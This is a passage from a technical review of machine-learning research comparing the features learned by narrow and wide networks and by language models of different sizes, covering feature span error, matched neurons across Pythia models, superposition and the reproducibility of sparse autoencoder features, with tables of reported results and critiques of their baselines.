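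Similarity that comes from the inputs is a more serious problem, and neither an unbiased estimator nor a fixed number of units removes it. As the earlier example of random linear layers showed, width alone can raise this similarity without any training. It could also explain why early layers leveled off first, since they are closest to the shared inputs. The same paper provides some evidence against this explanation. Its trained networks were much less similar to untrained networks than to each other, so training had replaced much of the original structure, but this comparison did not vary the width.

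No one seems to have recalculated the 2018 and 2019 results using untrained networks of each width, or even shuffled inputs, as a baseline. The closest work is Gröger and colleagues' calibration of pretrained image models, which are different networks from those in the 2018 and 2019 studies.

A small experiment avoids the problem by keeping the compared layer the same size, so the number of compared units can't explain its result. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) trained classifiers on points in a plane, with three hidden layers of 16 to 256 units followed by a final representation of two units. It used 20 seeds at each width and analysed only networks with over 90 per cent accuracy. As the hidden layers widened, the two-unit representations became more similar across seeds, and the similarity varied less from pair to pair. But the networks'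 output probabilities also became more alike, and the paper proves that sufficiently close outputs, by a suitable measure, force this last representation to be similar. The result therefore shows that wider networks are more alike in their outputs and in the layer that directly produces them, but the experiment did not compare the hidden layers whose width it varied.

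## Do wide networks contain the features of narrow ones, and the reverse?

A wide network might have every feature of a narrow one plus some others, or each might have features that the other lacks. A symmetric score can't distinguish these cases. In the earlier 3-3-6 example, soft matching gives X and Z a score of only 0.5, although Z has exact copies of all of X's units.

Weighted sums of Z's units reproduce X's units perfectly, so Z contains X. X does not contain Z, because weighted sums of X's units, even with a constant added, leave an average of 40 per cent of the variance in Z's units unexplained.

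### Predicting units in both directions

Duzgun and colleagues call this measure the feature span error (FSE) and apply it to the last hidden layer. To predict the units of network B from those of network A, they take each unit j of B in turn and use ridge regression, which finds the weights c that minimise

‖Ac − bⱼ‖² + (λ/2)‖c‖²

Here A is the first network's activation table and bⱼ is the column for unit j. The second term penalises large weights, which limits overfitting when A has many correlated columns. If R²ⱼ is the share of unit j's variance that the regression predicts, then

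FSE(A → B) = (1/N_B) Σⱼ (1 − R²ⱼ)

where N_B is the number of units in B. An error of 0 means that every unit of B is a weighted sum of A's units.

A narrow network has fewer columns to predict with, so it would be at a disadvantage even if its features were just as good. Duzgun and colleagues therefore train narrow networks from different seeds and join their activation tables side by side. To predict a wide network, they join enough narrow ones to match its parameter count. If the narrow networks are a sixteenth as wide, this takes about 250 of them, and the joined table has roughly 16 times as many columns as the wide network's.

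Even two wide networks don't predict each other perfectly, so the comparison also needs a seed ceiling. The feature span gap is the joined narrow networks' error minus the error of a second wide network:

FSG = FSE(joined narrow → wide) − FSE(second wide → wide)

Duzgun and colleagues trained VGG-16 and ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10. The table shows the errors on test images.

| Width of predicting networks | Number joined | Error, ResNet-18 | Error, VGG-16 | Accuracy of one network (ResNet, VGG) |
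|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 5.1% | 6.9% | 95.3%, 94.0% |
| Half | 4 | 4.1% | 5.1% | 94.6%, 92.8% |
| Quarter | 16 | 6.1% | 6.6% | 92.7%, 90.3% |
| Eighth | 64 | 12.1% | 11.3% | 89.3%, 85.9% |
| Sixteenth | about 250 | 18.5% | 20.9% | 84.3%, 76.5% |

Four joined half-width networks predicted a wide network slightly better than another wide network did. At a sixteenth of the width, the joined networks did worse by 13 to 14 percentage points. A small Transformer trained on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, showed the same pattern down to an eighth of its width. Untrained narrow networks predicted untrained wide ones well at every width, so the gap between narrow and wide networks must arise during training.

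The reverse comparison gave a similar result. A wide network predicted the features of half-width networks about as well as other half-width networks did, but it did not predict part of what networks an eighth or a sixteenth as wide had learned. At these widths, neither the wide network nor the narrow one contains all of the other's features.

Some of the gap follows from the difference in accuracy. A classifier computes its answer from weighted sums of the units in its last hidden layer. If a wide network classifies more images correctly than any weighted sums of the narrow networks' units can, its last layer must contain something those units lack. This might be a new visual feature, or just a more reliable signal for a class such as "cat". The large explained share is also ambiguous, because any two accurate classifiers must share the directions that separate the ten classes.

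The error also weights every unit equally, so if a wide network has many copies of one feature that the narrow networks miss, that feature can account for most of the error.

### What the unexplained parts contribute

Duzgun and colleagues next tested whether the unexplained parts, or residuals, help with the task. They trained linear classifiers on the joined narrow features, with and without the wide network's residual. The residual raised accuracy, and it helped more when the networks were narrower. Adding the narrow networks' residual to the wide features did not improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

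The gain from the wide residual is almost automatic. The residual is the wide network's activations minus a weighted sum of the narrow ones, so a linear classifier given both the narrow features and the residual can add that sum back and recover the wide features exactly. It should therefore do about as well as the wide network. The more informative result is that a classifier that, by the same reasoning, had access to all the features of both kinds of network did no better than one with the wide features alone.

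They also trained classifiers on each residual alone, using the narrowest networks of each design. Guessing would give about 33 per cent accuracy on MNLI and 10 per cent on CIFAR-10.

| Features given to the classifier | Transformer, MNLI | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual of the wide network | 51.0% | 53.5% | 56.4% |
| Untrained wide network | 51.4% | 28.7% | 19.0% |
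| Residual of the narrow networks | 31.5% | 17.8% | 40.1% |
| Untrained narrow networks, joined | 47.0% | 34.3% | 47.5% |

In the image classifiers, the wide residual contains much more information about the labels than an untrained wide network does, but in the Transformer it contains no more. The narrow residual always predicts the labels worse than untrained narrow networks do. For VGG-16 it still predicts them far better than guessing, so it contains some information about them. The wide network probably has the same information about the labels in another form.

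Features that are redundant for one task can still be useful for another. Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, joined networks that differed only in their seed and compared them with a single network of the same total size. The joined networks did little better on the original task, but substantially better in several scenarios with new tasks or new kinds of data. The narrow networks' residual might therefore be useful on tasks that Duzgun and colleagues didn't test.

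Partial overlap also occurs between networks trained by different methods. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) combined half of one image model's final representation with half of another's. A classifier trained on the two halves was more accurate than one trained on either model's full representation, and the gain was larger when the two models' training methods differed more. The paper concludes that such models have overlapping features but that neither model has all of the other's features.

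### A toy task that needs several features at once

Duzgun and colleagues built an artificial task to show how a wide network could learn something that many narrow ones miss. Each input consists of seven patches. Five contain a fixed signal vector multiplied by a random sign, s₁ to s₅, each +1 or −1. The other two contain noise. The correct answer is

y = sign(s₁ + s₂ + s₃·s₄·s₅)

This is a majority vote among s₁, s₂ and the product s₃s₄s₅. Half the time s₁ and s₂ agree, and they determine the answer. When they disagree, the product determines the answer, and a network that uses only s₁ and s₂ does no better than chance. Its accuracy is therefore ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%.

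| Signs the network knows | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| s₁ | 75% |
| s₁ and s₂ | 75% |
| s₃ and s₄ | 50% |
| s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄ | 75% |
| s₃, s₄ and s₅ | 75% |
| all five | 100% |

Networks with 100 or 250 units in their first layer reached only 74 per cent accuracy, even when joined to give 30,000 units in total. Networks with 10,000 units or more reached 100 per cent. Since s₁ alone would also give 75 per cent, Duzgun and colleagues examined the first-layer units to find out which signs the narrow networks had learned. The narrow networks had units for s₁ and s₂, but none of them had learned the three vectors in the product.

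The random initial weights explain this. Each first-layer unit subtracts 1 before its ReLU, so it responds to a signal vector only if its weights point strongly enough in that direction. With the paper's settings, about 0.11 per cent of units respond to any given vector at the start, counting responses to either sign. A network of 10,000 units therefore starts with about 11 such units per vector, while a network of 100 units has about a one in ten chance of having any. A unit that responds to nothing receives no useful training signal, and weight decay shrinks its weights further, so a network rarely learns to respond to a vector that none of its units responded to at the start.

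A unit for s₁ improves accuracy immediately, but a unit for s₃ helps only if the same network also has units for s₄ and s₅. A 100-unit network has only about a 1 in 800 chance of starting with all three. Joining 300 such networks after training doesn't solve this, because a linear classifier can't multiply a sign from one network by signs from two others.

The toy task uses a threshold and starting weights chosen to make responsive units rare, so it shows a possible mechanism but not how often that mechanism operates in real networks. It also illustrates only one direction, since the narrow networks learn nothing that the wide ones miss.

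### Missing features or nonlinear versions of shared ones?

A large feature span error can mean that a network lacks the information, or that it has the information in a form that weighted sums can't extract. For an example of the second case using the same product, suppose one network has three units that give s₃, s₄ and s₅, and another has a single unit that gives their product. The three units determine the product exactly, but the product is uncorrelated with every weighted sum of the three signs, so the error is 1, the worst possible score.

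Allowing any nonlinear prediction would instead make the test too permissive, because an untrained layer that preserves its input would count as containing every feature that any network could compute from that input. A useful test has to limit how much computation the prediction can use.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2019) set such a limit in *Knowledge Consistency between Neural Networks and Beyond*. They predicted a layer of one network from a layer of another, using a small network with three branches, which contain zero, one and two ReLU steps. A penalty on the nonlinear branches pushes as much of the prediction as possible into the linear one. The table converts their results into approximate shares of the variance, for pairs of networks that were trained to recognise 200 bird species and differed only in seed.

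| Layer | Linear | One or two nonlinear steps | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fourth convolutional | 82% | 10% | 9% |
| AlexNet, fifth convolutional | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| VGG-16, conv4-3 | 81% | 7% | 12% |
| VGG-16, conv5-3 | 78% | 3% | 19% |
| ResNet-34, last convolutional | 19% | 4% | 78% |

The nonlinear branches recovered more than half of what the linear branch had missed in AlexNet, but only about 5 per cent in ResNet-34. So nonlinear versions of shared features can make up most of what a linear prediction misses, or very little of it. These percentages come from networks of equal width trained on a small dataset, so they don't apply to the networks of Duzgun and colleagues, who tried only linear predictions. The gap Duzgun and colleagues found is solid evidence that narrow and wide networks differ in what a linear classifier can extract from them, but weaker evidence that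 they detect different things.

Liang and colleagues also compared a weak network, AlexNet (57.0 per cent accuracy), with a strong one, ResNet-34 (73.1 per cent). They predicted the ResNet's layer from AlexNet's, added back the residual (the part the prediction missed) and trained a new classifier on the result. A prediction plus its residual is the original layer, so the classifier was trained on the ResNet's own features and matched the ResNet's accuracy, 16.1 points above AlexNet's. They interpret this gain as confirmation that AlexNet had blind spots, but it is the accuracy gap that already existed between the two networks.

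### Wide and narrow networks with equal accuracy

Comparing networks that perform equally well removes the effect of accuracy. In *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) trained two classifiers of handwritten digits whose second-to-last layers had 20 and 2,048 units. Both reached 99.0 per cent accuracy.

They examined these layers with activation atlases, which show what a layer responds to as a whole rather than unit by unit. The method arranges the layer's activations for many images on a plane, with similar ones close together. It then divides the plane into a grid, averages the activations in each cell, and generates an image that pushes the layer's activations in the direction of that average.

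Both networks grouped the images by digit, but the wide one also had groups within the digits, such as 4s with a closed top, 2s with a loop and 7s with a crossbar. When the digits were shifted horizontally, the wide layer arranged each digit's images in a ring by the size of the shift. The narrow layer had no clear arrangement of this kind. With CIFAR-10 photographs, the wide network separated cars by colour and horses by the direction they faced, although it was no more accurate than the narrow one (82 versus 83 per cent).

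Individual units showed the opposite trend. The images that most activated single units looked like digits in the narrow network but not in the wide one. Matching units one by one could therefore miss features that a wide network represents with groups of units.

Gilboa and Gur-Ari then tested whether the additional information was usable. They trained networks to predict the size of the shift, froze them, and trained a new linear classifier on top of each to identify the digit. Accuracy on the shift hardly depended on width, but accuracy on the digit rose considerably with width. The same happened when they trained networks to sort photographs into three broad categories and then trained classifiers to identify the finer categories within them.

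This is good evidence that a wide layer can contain information that is less accessible in an equally accurate narrow layer. It is less certain that the wide network learned that information. Digit accuracy rose fastest up to a width of 784, the number of pixels in the image, and at that width it only equalled the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the pixels. Below that width, the layers may simply have been discarding parts of the image. Above it, widening even a random ReLU layer gives a linear classifier more functions of the pixels to use. Gilboa and Gur-Ari found no clusters in an atlas of an untrained network, but they didn't report training classifiers on untrained layers of each width. The narrower networks in the digit experiment were also deeper, to keep the number of parameters constant.

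### Rare features

If width adds features, some features should be more likely than others to appear only in wide networks. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact order in which features are added as width grows, for a linear network that learns several tasks at once. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task times the feature's importance within that task. The best network with N hidden units keeps the N features with the highest utilities.

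Suppose task A makes up 85 per cent of the data and task B 15 per cent, and the importance of each task's features falls as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on.

| Rank | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's first | 0.850 |
| 2 | A's second | 0.213 |
| 3 | B's first | 0.150 |
| 4 | A's third | 0.094 |
| 5 | A's fourth | 0.053 |
| 6 | B's second | 0.038 |

A network with two units learns nothing about task B, however much data it is trained on, although it could represent B's first feature in place of one of A's. A network with three units learns both of the narrower network's features and B's first feature. In this model, the wider network therefore contains all the features of the narrower one, but not the reverse.

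Simulations with 32 tasks followed the predicted order and suggested why training has this effect. In a narrow network, updates from common tasks erase what the network has just learned from a rare task before another example of it arrives. A wide network has already almost solved the common tasks, so their updates are weak and the rare feature can build up.

Huang and colleagues then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two artificial tasks at controlled frequencies. One task was to compare two tokens by a hidden order, and the other was modular addition. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions of these tasks. The internal features needed for each task, such as a direction that encodes the hidden order, were also more clearly present in the larger models. The models received at most 210 billion tokens, and the larger ones learned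 the features faster, so some of the smaller models might have caught up with more training. The experiment also tracked only the features of the two added tasks, so although it found features that small models lack, it doesn't show that large models keep everything the small ones have.

In the theory, wide networks contain all the features of narrow ones, but Duzgun and colleagues' wide networks couldn't predict part of the narrow networks. The theory describes linear networks at their optimum, where a narrow network wouldn't benefit from learning anything that a wide one omits. A narrow ReLU network might instead combine several features in one unit that no weighted sum of the wide network's units reproduces. This would also explain why the unpredicted part didn't improve accuracy.

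### Matched units in larger and larger models

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (June 2026) counts matching units in much larger models, with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters for language and 80 million to 5 billion for vision. Two units from different models count as a match, or "Rosetta neurons", if each is the unit in its own model most correlated with the other. For language models, the correlations use about 10 million tokens of text.

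The number of matches grew more slowly than the number of units, in proportion to the number of units raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many units therefore has three to five times as many matches, and its ratio of matches to units is a third to a half as large. The clearest evidence comes from Pythia models of five sizes, each trained from two seeds on the same amount of text.

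| Pythia model | Units | Matches between two seeds | Share of units | Matches before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% | 51 |
| 31M | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% | 101 |
| 70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% | 143 |
| 160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% | 97 |
| 410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% | 106 |

The share for Pythia-160M is almost seven times the 1.26 per cent that Gurnee and colleagues called universal, largely because the new rule sets no minimum correlation and requires only that no better partner exists.

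The paper uses two null baselines. Untrained models produced few matches, and the number did not grow consistently with size. Shuffling one trained model's activations across text positions left only about 20 to 100 matches. The matches therefore depend on training and on shared responses to the same text.

Neither baseline tests whether the models share individual units or only a subspace. Suppose one layer has 1,000 uncorrelated units of equal variance and the other is a random rotation of it. Each of the million entries in their correlation matrix has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being the highest in both its row and its column, so about 500 pairs would count as matches despite being weakly correlated. Real layers are far from meeting these assumptions. By the same calculation, shuffling would leave half the units matched if all activations were independent and similarly distributed, but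 it left far fewer. The rotation baseline therefore has to be measured, as Gurnee and colleagues did for GPT-2.

The units' responses are better evidence that the matches are meaningful. As models grew larger, matched units became more selective, while unmatched units remained unselective. Matched units in larger Pythia models also responded more often to computer code and mathematics, relative to how common these are in the text. One matched unit in a 6.9-billion-parameter model picked out JavaScript almost perfectly from code in six programming languages. Silencing the 2,672 units of Pythia-160M that matched units in GPT-2 also worsened the Pythia model's predictions much more than silencing the same number of unmatched units from the same layers.

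Sampling may explain why these findings seem to conflict with the uninterpretable units that Gilboa and Gur-Ari found in wide networks. If only about 5 per cent of a large model's units have a match, a small random sample will contain mostly unselective units. The networks and tasks were also very different.

The unmatched units may still represent shared features. The paper explains the falling share of matched units with a model in which a network has too few units to give each feature its own. The most important features get units almost to themselves, while the rest are mixed together differently in each network. These mixed units correlate only weakly across networks, even when both networks represent the same features. The share of matched units could therefore fall even if the share of common features stayed constant or rose.

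This steady growth in matches appeared in the vision model DINOv2 but not in its successor, DINOv3, whose training pushes its internal representations to stay similar to those from earlier in training.

The study also doesn't show whether larger models contain the features of smaller ones, because it only pairs models of similar size. Two Pythia-410M models share 5,178 units, ten times the 517 shared by two Pythia-14M models, but the larger set may not include counterparts of the smaller one. The shift towards code and mathematics fits the idea that larger models add rarer features to the common ones, but a similar shift would appear if larger models replaced some of the smaller models' units with more specialised ones. Matching the 14M models directly with the 410M models would distinguish these two explanations.

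## Do language models of different sizes share features once superposition is undone?

Even when two Pythia models differ only in their random seed, only 5 to 17 per cent of their individual units can be matched. The other units may still contain shared features that are hidden by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, because each network may mix those features differently. Researchers try to undo this mixing with sparse autoencoders and then compare the recovered features.

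### Five features in two units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a small network to compress five features into two hidden units and then reconstruct all five. When the features were active on most inputs, the network represented the two most important at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network could represent all five by arranging their directions like the corners of a pentagon.

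The network reads each feature by projecting the hidden activations onto that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, this gives 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours on the pentagon and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 and applying a ReLU sets all four false readings to zero. But if features 1 and 3 are active together, their sum points exactly along feature 2's direction, and the network reads only feature 2. This interference does little harm when features are sparse. If each feature is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, both features in a given pair are active on one input in 10,000.

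If all five features are equally common and important, it doesn't matter which ones are neighbours. Suppose network P arranges them around the pentagon in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and network Q in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. The table shows the hidden activations when only one feature is active.

| Active feature | P, unit 1 | P, unit 2 | Q, unit 1 | Q, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
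| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 | 0.31 | −0.95 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 | −0.81 | 0.59 |

Both networks store the same five features and read each one correctly when it is active alone. But if the features are independent and have equal variance, every unit of P has a correlation of exactly 0 with every unit of Q. Linear CKA and all the canonical correlations are then also 0, so superposition can cause even measures that don't depend on the choice of axes to fail to detect shared features.

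Real networks may not differ this much. Gong, Lai and colleagues report in *Signal in the Noise* that superposition in language models isn't random, and that seemingly unrelated features overlap in similar ways across model designs.

### Undoing the mixture

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the list of feature directions from the activations alone. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write a layer's activations x as

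x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, fᵢ(x) is how strongly the feature is active, and b is a constant. The SAE's first half, the encoder, calculates each fᵢ(x) from a weighted sum of the activations followed by a ReLU. Its second half, the decoder, adds up the directions. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the fᵢ, which keeps most features inactive on any one input. Many newer SAEs use a rule called TopK instead of the penalty, keeping only the k most active features and setting the others to zero.

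Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a 512-unit layer. The researcher chooses how many features an SAE has, so that number doesn't measure how many features the network has.

For P and Q, a successful SAE would recover five directions in each network. Each feature recovered from P would be active on the same inputs as its counterpart in Q, so the features would match perfectly even though the units don't match at all. Longon and colleagues prove more generally that if two networks mix the same features, the features are sparse enough, and the recovery is exact, matching the recovered features one-to-one gives a score of 1.

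Longon and colleagues then tested how close real SAEs come. In their toy networks with 64 possible features, comparing SAE features instead of units sharply raised the soft matching score between seeds for networks of 16 and 32 units, to nearly 1 for those with 32. The score fell for 8-unit networks, perhaps because the two seeds had stored different features. They also compared pairs of image classifiers on 50,000 photographs. Using SAE features raised the score in both tested layers of a vision Transformer and in the deeper of two tested layers of a ResNet50, but lowered it in the ResNet50's middle layer.

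SAEs also lose information, which could explain that fall. Linear regression can already remix features, so replacing the units of both networks with SAE features should barely lower the regression score if the SAEs only undo the mixing. In most cases, the replacement did lower the score. Replacing only the units used to make the predictions generally raised it, and also improved predictions of one person's brain activity by 13.9 per cent for the ResNet50 and 3.5 per cent for the Transformer. These results suggest that superposition hides some agreement, but the networks in each pair were the same size and none were language models.

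### Comparing feature lists across model sizes

Researchers can match SAE features by their activations or by their directions. To match by activations, they run the same text through both models and correlate the features' activations token by token. This works for models of any width that divide text into the same tokens. To match by directions, they compute cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. This works only when both SAEs describe the same activation space.

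Bricken and colleagues made an early comparison of individual SAE features in two one-layer language models. They concluded cautiously that features seem to "have some existence beyond individual models". Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, extended the idea to larger models of different sizes. They asked whether matched features also have similar relations to one another, in four steps:

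1. Pair each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other whose activations correlate with it most.
2. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs with no word in common among the five tokens that activate them most.
3. Where several features chose the same partner, discard those pairs too.
4. List the remaining directions of each SAE in matching order, and compare the two lists with SVCCA and RSA. Each row is now a feature instead of an input.

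The null baseline repeats the last step with randomly paired features. Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, two Google models with about 2 and 9 billion parameters, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs, and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Middle layers were also the most similar between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M.

The high SVCCA score is probably weaker evidence than it seems. Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features related to one topic, and their random scores show how the measure behaved. The absolute correlation between two unrelated lists of n numbers averages about 0.8/√n.

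| Topic (Pythia-70M and 160M) | Pairs (n) | SVCCA, matched | SVCCA, random | 0.8/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The random scores are almost exactly what comparing a single direction from each SAE would give. With ten directions from each, 24 random pairs would score more than 0.5. SVCCA therefore seems to have discarded all but one main direction, in which case the score of 0.70 means that the matched features of the two Gemma models fall in a similar order along one axis. RSA is a better guide to the whole arrangement because it compares the distances between all the matched features. Its score of 0.195 is far above chance but low.

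The scores also apply only to the pairs that passed the filters, usually about 20 per cent. In a test on a one-layer model, discarding the pairs that responded mainly to full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, so filtering can change the scores considerably.

As a further control, Lan and colleagues compared SAEs trained on Pythia-70M with SAEs trained on a copy with random weights, and found little similarity. This makes it less likely that the sparsity of the text alone explains their results. But Mahner and colleagues found that untrained vision models can resemble each other, so a stricter control would compare SAEs from two untrained language models of different sizes.

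### SAEs disagree about the same model

Comparing SAEs across models is difficult mainly because two SAEs trained on the same model often find different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. They paired the features one-to-one twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing.

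Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. The larger model may not explain the drop, because the share also fell on Pythia-160M when the SAEs had more features.

Even across nine SAEs trained on the same Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42 per cent chance of appearing in each new SAE, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight. Some features must therefore recur in almost every SAE and others in almost none.

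Some of the features without a good match are still meaningful. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted where it was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The feature assigned to it in the other SAE responds to fragments of words.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, report much lower agreement. In three language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and in pruned copies of them, only 1.1 to 3.9 per cent of features matched between seeds. Two features counted as a match only if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

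The stricter rule is probably not the main reason, because Paulo and Belrose found that one-to-one pairing and taking the nearest neighbour gave nearly the same share. A bigger difference is that Borobia and colleagues trained their SAEs on 1.5 million tokens, while Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion for Pythia.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of data directly by training SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B and comparing each with an SAE trained on 500 million. The table gives the share of features with the same partner in both pairings, and the share that also had cosine similarities above 0.7. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features per batch of tokens.

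| Activation vectors | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, also above 0.7 | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

SAEs trained on 25 million vectors reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million, but most of their features were still below the 0.7 threshold. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE's individual features are reproducible.

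Two SAEs with different seeds would probably agree less than this. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matched feature has the same index in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). That would almost never happen by chance among more than 16,000 indices, so the SAEs presumably started from the same weights.

### What SAE instability does to cross-model figures

The pruning experiments show how misleading a shared start can be. Borobia and colleagues deleted 20 per cent of Gemma 3 1B's weights, sparing those that mattered most to the activations, and trained a new SAE on the pruned model. The new SAE matched 84 per cent of the features of an SAE trained on the intact model, but two SAEs trained on the intact model from different seeds matched on only 2.7 per cent of features.

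A pruned model can't resemble the original more than the original resembles itself. The large gap probably arises because both SAEs in the pruning comparison used seed 0, so their features started in the same places and often stayed close to them. Borobia and colleagues interpret the gap as confirmation that they are measuring real effects of pruning. The comparison can show that one pruning method changes the activations more than another, but 84 per cent is not an estimate of how many of the model's features survive.

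Paulo and Belrose warn of a similar problem in Gemma Scope, a widely used collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Every SAE in it started from the same seed, which could inflate the agreement between layers of one model. This matters less for Lan and colleagues' comparison of Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, because the models have different widths, so the same seed does not give their SAEs the same starting directions.

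Even with independent seeds, a cross-model score should be compared with a seed ceiling, which here is the score between SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds. For example, if two models share 21 per cent of their SAE features, but two SAEs trained on either model alone share only 42 per cent, the cross-model score is half the ceiling.

Dividing by the ceiling is only a rough correction, because features differ so much in how often they recur across SAE seeds. The most reproducible features could be the ones two models share, or the ones in which they differ. A more informative test would first find the features that recur across seeds in each model, then match only those across models.

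### Which features recur

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. 52 per cent of the features were stable, recurring in at least 95 per cent of the SAEs, and 10 per cent were unstable, recurring in at most 5 per cent.

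Removing the stable features from the SAE's reconstruction clearly worsened GPT-2's predictions, while removing four times as many unstable features had only a small effect. Unstable features more often respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. More training reduced their share only up to a point, and about 8 per cent of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues explain the instability with a small artificial example. They created activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions. Of these, 80 could point anywhere and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds nearly always recovered the 80. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because SAEs can divide up the same plane in different ways. Two SAEs can therefore share a subspace but use different axes within it, as networks C and D do.

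In GPT-2, the unstable features of one SAE span nearly the same subspace as those of another, which fits this explanation. But the subspace is large. Its effective dimension is about 60 per cent of the layer's, compared with 80 per cent for the stable features, and part of that difference may arise because there are far fewer unstable features. The evidence therefore supports shared subspaces as one source of instability, but doesn't show that they account for every unstable feature.

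Gerasimov and colleagues got a clearer result from a control in which they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, but automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well. Recurrence is therefore better evidence than a good description that a feature came from the language model's training.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict a feature's stability from a single SAE. The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Crowded features recurred more often than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region leaves more ways to choose the axes. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one was more crowded about 82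 per cent of the time.

A feature in a crowded region might pass the 0.7 threshold just because an unrelated direction in the other SAE is nearby. Lim and colleagues tested for this by comparing the features' activations. Matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, while a feature and its second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. The matches were therefore active on the same tokens, especially in the most crowded regions.

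This seems to conflict with the artificial example, where the crowded directions were the unstable ones, but moderate crowding in many dimensions may leave directions much less freedom to vary than extreme crowding in two. Twenty directions in a plane are only 18 degrees apart on average, whereas Lim and colleagues found almost no near-duplicates in their SAEs.

Lim and colleagues also studied models of different sizes, and measured how many features recurred in both of two other SAEs.

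| Model | Features in SAE | Training tokens | Recurring in both other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 1 billion | 64.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 12,288 | 1 billion | 67.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 16,384 | 500 million | 56.2% |

The share for Pythia-410M is lower, but its SAEs had half as much training, so there is no clear trend with model size. A rule fitted only on Pythia-70M, which combined crowding with five other statistics, predicted which features were stable in the two larger models almost as well as rules fitted on those models. The properties that make an SAE feature reproducible are therefore similar at all three sizes. Lim and colleagues did not match features across sizes, so the stable features of Pythia-70M may differ from those of Pythia-410M.

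These shares may also be too high. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each gave their SAEs the training data in the same order, which probably makes the features easier to match.

### Do scaling laws rule out shared features?

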